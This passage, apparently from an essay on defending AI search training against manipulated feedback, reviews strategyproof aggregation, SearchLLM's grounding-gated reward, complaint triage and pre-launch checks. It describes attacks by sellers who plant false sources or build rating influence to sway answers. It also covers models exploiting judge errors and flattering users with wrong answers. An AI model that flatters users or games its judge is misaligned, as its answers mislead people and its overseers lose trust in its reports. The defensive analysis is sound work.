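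People can also pull a model further towards their own taste by overstating how strong that taste is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that this is always possible when training ignores who gave each rating.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a fully strategyproof method can be very bad at pleasing people. With k raters, its result can be k times worse than the best one available. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options.

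They therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each quality, such as detail or clarity, and takes the median across raters. Because these estimates are uncertain, it then picks the system whose worst score across the plausible medians is highest. Each time raters give four times as many ratings, the most anyone can gain by lying falls by half. But the proof assumes that the system can adjust each quality independently. It also assumes that every rater has judged a wide range of answers, whereas most people who use AI search rate very few.

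**Rewarding accuracy.** Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give more influence to people who turn out to be right. Drivers might report how likely it is that a road is congested, and sensors in the road later show whether it was. After each round,

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × (report − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if it wasn't, and α sets how quickly the weights change. A driver who thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion and reports 60% can expect a squared error of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, compared with 0.4 for reporting 100%. Drivers therefore keep the most weight on average by reporting honestly. When there are no sensors and the company judges drivers by how well they agree with one another, they can gain by copying the majority.

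In a simulation with five raters, the most accurate one had more than 90% of the influence after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to report whether radio channels were busy. They prove that the incentive to lie stays small even when the later check is occasionally wrong.

In AI search, this could work for opening hours or share prices, where the correct answer soon becomes known. For other subjects, specialists would have to check a sample of answers. The proof also assumes that people want influence for its own sake, but a seller wants one particular answer. The seller could gain influence by rating hundreds of other answers accurately, then use it to sway the answer about the spray.

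*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum, for cases where nobody can check the truth. These methods use payments to encourage people to give their real opinions, but those opinions can still be mistaken. If most users sincerely but wrongly believe that the spray is safe for grass, their honest feedback will support the wrong answer.

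### SearchLLM and its grounding gate

The most complete example of a system that rewards something other than approval is SearchLLM, the language model behind AI search on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform also called Xiaohongshu. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model plans its response to a query, selects evidence from the pages the search has found, and writes the answer. RedNote trains SearchLLM with a reward based on how each answer is judged against written criteria, and uses data on users' behaviour to test the finished model.

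The criteria form two groups. The first covers minimum requirements, such as whether the answer's claims are correct and supported, whether the answer contradicts itself, and whether the system declines to answer when there is no evidence. The second covers how useful the answer is, including whether it puts the main point first, addresses several aspects of the question, and avoids repetition. Simple rules check format and length, and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the rest.

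Wu and colleagues used two groups of experts to check the language model's judgements. One group scored answers without seeing the model's reasoning, while the other saw both the reasoning and the evidence. People who see a model's reasoning may trust it too readily, but they are also more likely to notice a subtle error. When the two groups disagreed, senior experts decided. Each new version of the judging system had to do at least as well as the previous one on a fixed test, then run alongside the live service before going into use.

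The two groups of criteria combine into one reward:

gate = geometric mean of (s + δ) ÷ (1 + δ)

reward = gate × quality

Here, s is the score on each minimum requirement, from 0 to 1, and quality is a weighted average of the usefulness scores. The geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, so one very low score pulls the result down. The small number δ keeps the gate from reaching exactly zero, because a zero gate would make training unstable.

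If δ is 0.05 and an answer recommending the homemade weed spray scores 1, 1 and 0 on three grounding checks, the failed check contributes 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.048. The cube root of 1 × 1 × 0.048 is about 0.36. The table compares this answer with a duller one that passes every check.

| Answer | Grounding scores | Quality | Gate × quality | Equal average of mean grounding and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
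| Attractive but ungrounded | 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Plain but grounded | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The gate favours the grounded answer, while a simple average would favour the other answer. RedNote used a stricter δ of 0.01, which lowers the gate's value in this example to about 0.21.

The gate weakens as requirements are added. RedNote lists nine, including format and length. If all nine count equally and an answer fails one, the gate is about 0.60 even with the stricter δ. The attractive answer would then score 0.54 and beat the grounded one. A false claim will often fail more than one check, and two failures lower the gate to 0.36. Still, a company that wants factual support to be decisive should give it a separate gate.

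RedNote's researchers trained SearchLLM on 500,000 queries, including some that users had complained about. It scored higher than a version trained on a weighted sum of the same criteria, both for avoiding unsupported claims (0.984 versus 0.971) and for using evidence well (0.709 versus 0.586). It scored very slightly lower on basic answer quality. These scores came from the same judging system that supplied the training reward, so they partly reflect the model learning what that system rewards. Experts who compared answers to 1,000 queries without knowing which model had written them also preferred SearchLLM, which is stronger evidence.

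When someone asked about bumps on a succulent's leaves, the older model correctly named the disease as anthracnose but called it bacterial and recommended antibiotics. SearchLLM identified it as fungal and recommended a fungicide. Few users would notice the older model's error, and because its answer was clear and practical, a worried plant owner might well have given it a thumbs-up.

In live A/B tests, each version received 10% of traffic. Compared with the existing model, SearchLLM increased "valid consumption", the share of sessions in which users stayed on the answer for more than five seconds, by 1.03%. The rate at which users immediately reworded their search fell by 2.81%. Both changes were statistically significant. A daily human audit of sampled answers found that severe errors remained rare.

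These results suggest that a company can put grounding first without losing users. They don't show how much the gate contributed, because the existing model was trained by an entirely different method. Five seconds on a page is also weak evidence that an answer helped. But since these measures were not the training reward, the model had less opportunity to learn tricks that raise them.

SearchLLM's design prevents false thumbs-up ratings from directly teaching the model a claim, but this safeguard can fail if the judging system makes mistakes. The judging system agreed with experts 92% of the time on whether individual claims were supported, compared with 53% and 67% for two alternatives. It agreed with them only 78% of the time on whether an answer was consistent with itself.

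Training amplifies the judge's remaining mistakes. RedNote's model generated 16 answers to each query and learned from those that scored best. Suppose all 16 contain a false claim and each has an independent 8% chance of getting past the judge. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or about 74%. Any answer that gets past receives a full gate score, and training makes similar answers more likely. Experts therefore have to keep checking the judge on new answers as the model changes.

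An answer can also be faithful to a false source. If the seller falsely writes in a planted forum post that the spray is safe for grass, an answer that repeats the claim is still supported by its source. SearchLLM's reward includes a separate check of factual knowledge, which may catch well-known falsehoods but is less likely to catch false claims about a product that went on sale last week.

### Using complaints to find errors

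RedNote's use of complaints suggests a safer way to use feedback. A company can use complaints to choose which claims to check, without letting them determine the answer. If someone reports that the spray killed their lawn, the system can find the claim about grass, search for independent evidence, and send the case to a specialist if the sources disagree. Only a confirmed error becomes a training example or a test for the next version. A false complaint wastes some time, but it doesn't directly change the answer.

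Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that complaints helped models repair their answers, which supports this approach. Some of the errors they planted were omissions, such as a delete command missing the condition that limits it to inactive accounts. Comparing each sentence with its source would miss an error like that, because every remaining sentence might be correct, but a user who ran the command would notice it.

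It would be sensible to use a different, more capable model for the checking step. In that study, the larger model was right 72% of the time when judging errors it could not have fixed on its own, compared with 88% for other errors. The smaller model was right 68% of the time when judging its own revisions, while a stronger judge was right 81% of the time. These judges did not look up sources, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test whether that would have helped.

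An attacker could also flood the system with false complaints. Suppose specialists can check 1,000 complaints a day, and users submit 1,000 honest ones. If 9,000 false complaints arrive as well and the company picks which to check at random, specialists will check only about 100 of the honest ones. Account limits also help against this kind of attack.

Users can't report errors they don't notice, such as the warning missing from the liver overview, so a company also has to check answers that drew no complaints, including popular ones.

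### Checks before a launch

The last safeguard is to test each new version for accuracy and citation support, and to block it if it does worse, however much users like it. OpenAI promised something similar after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update. This safeguard addresses a failure that no filter on ratings can catch, in which a model learns from sincere users to please them with wrong answers.

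Such a check needs to be large. Suppose a new version raises the rate of serious errors from 1% to 1.5%. In a sample of 500 answers from each version, specialists would expect to find five errors from the old version and seven or eight from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. They would have to check nearly 8,000 answers from each version to have a four in five chance of detecting the increase. Automated judges can do this cheaply, but if the company uses the same judge for training and for the launch decision, the new version may have learned during training to exploit that judge's mistakes.

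If users' votes contribute to the decision, the company should know how many false votes could have changed the result. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives such a number for each claim that one model is better than another. With high probability, either the claim is correct or more than that number of votes were false. The guarantee holds even if attackers watch the leaderboard and cheat in bursts. On real votes, claims about clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. With a limit of five votes per account, an attacker would need more than 400 accounts to exceed that.

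The certificate has to match the kind of attack. A certificate designed for added votes can fail if an attacker can change existing votes after seeing them. One that covers such changes counts each altered vote roughly twice. Neither certificate shows whether honest voters preferred the more accurate model.

Rare subjects need extra attention at this stage as well. A random sample of 8,000 queries might include no questions about the new weed spray, so a version that had learned the seller's claim could pass. The company can make this less likely by adding rare queries to the test, especially those for which a few accounts supplied most of the ratings.
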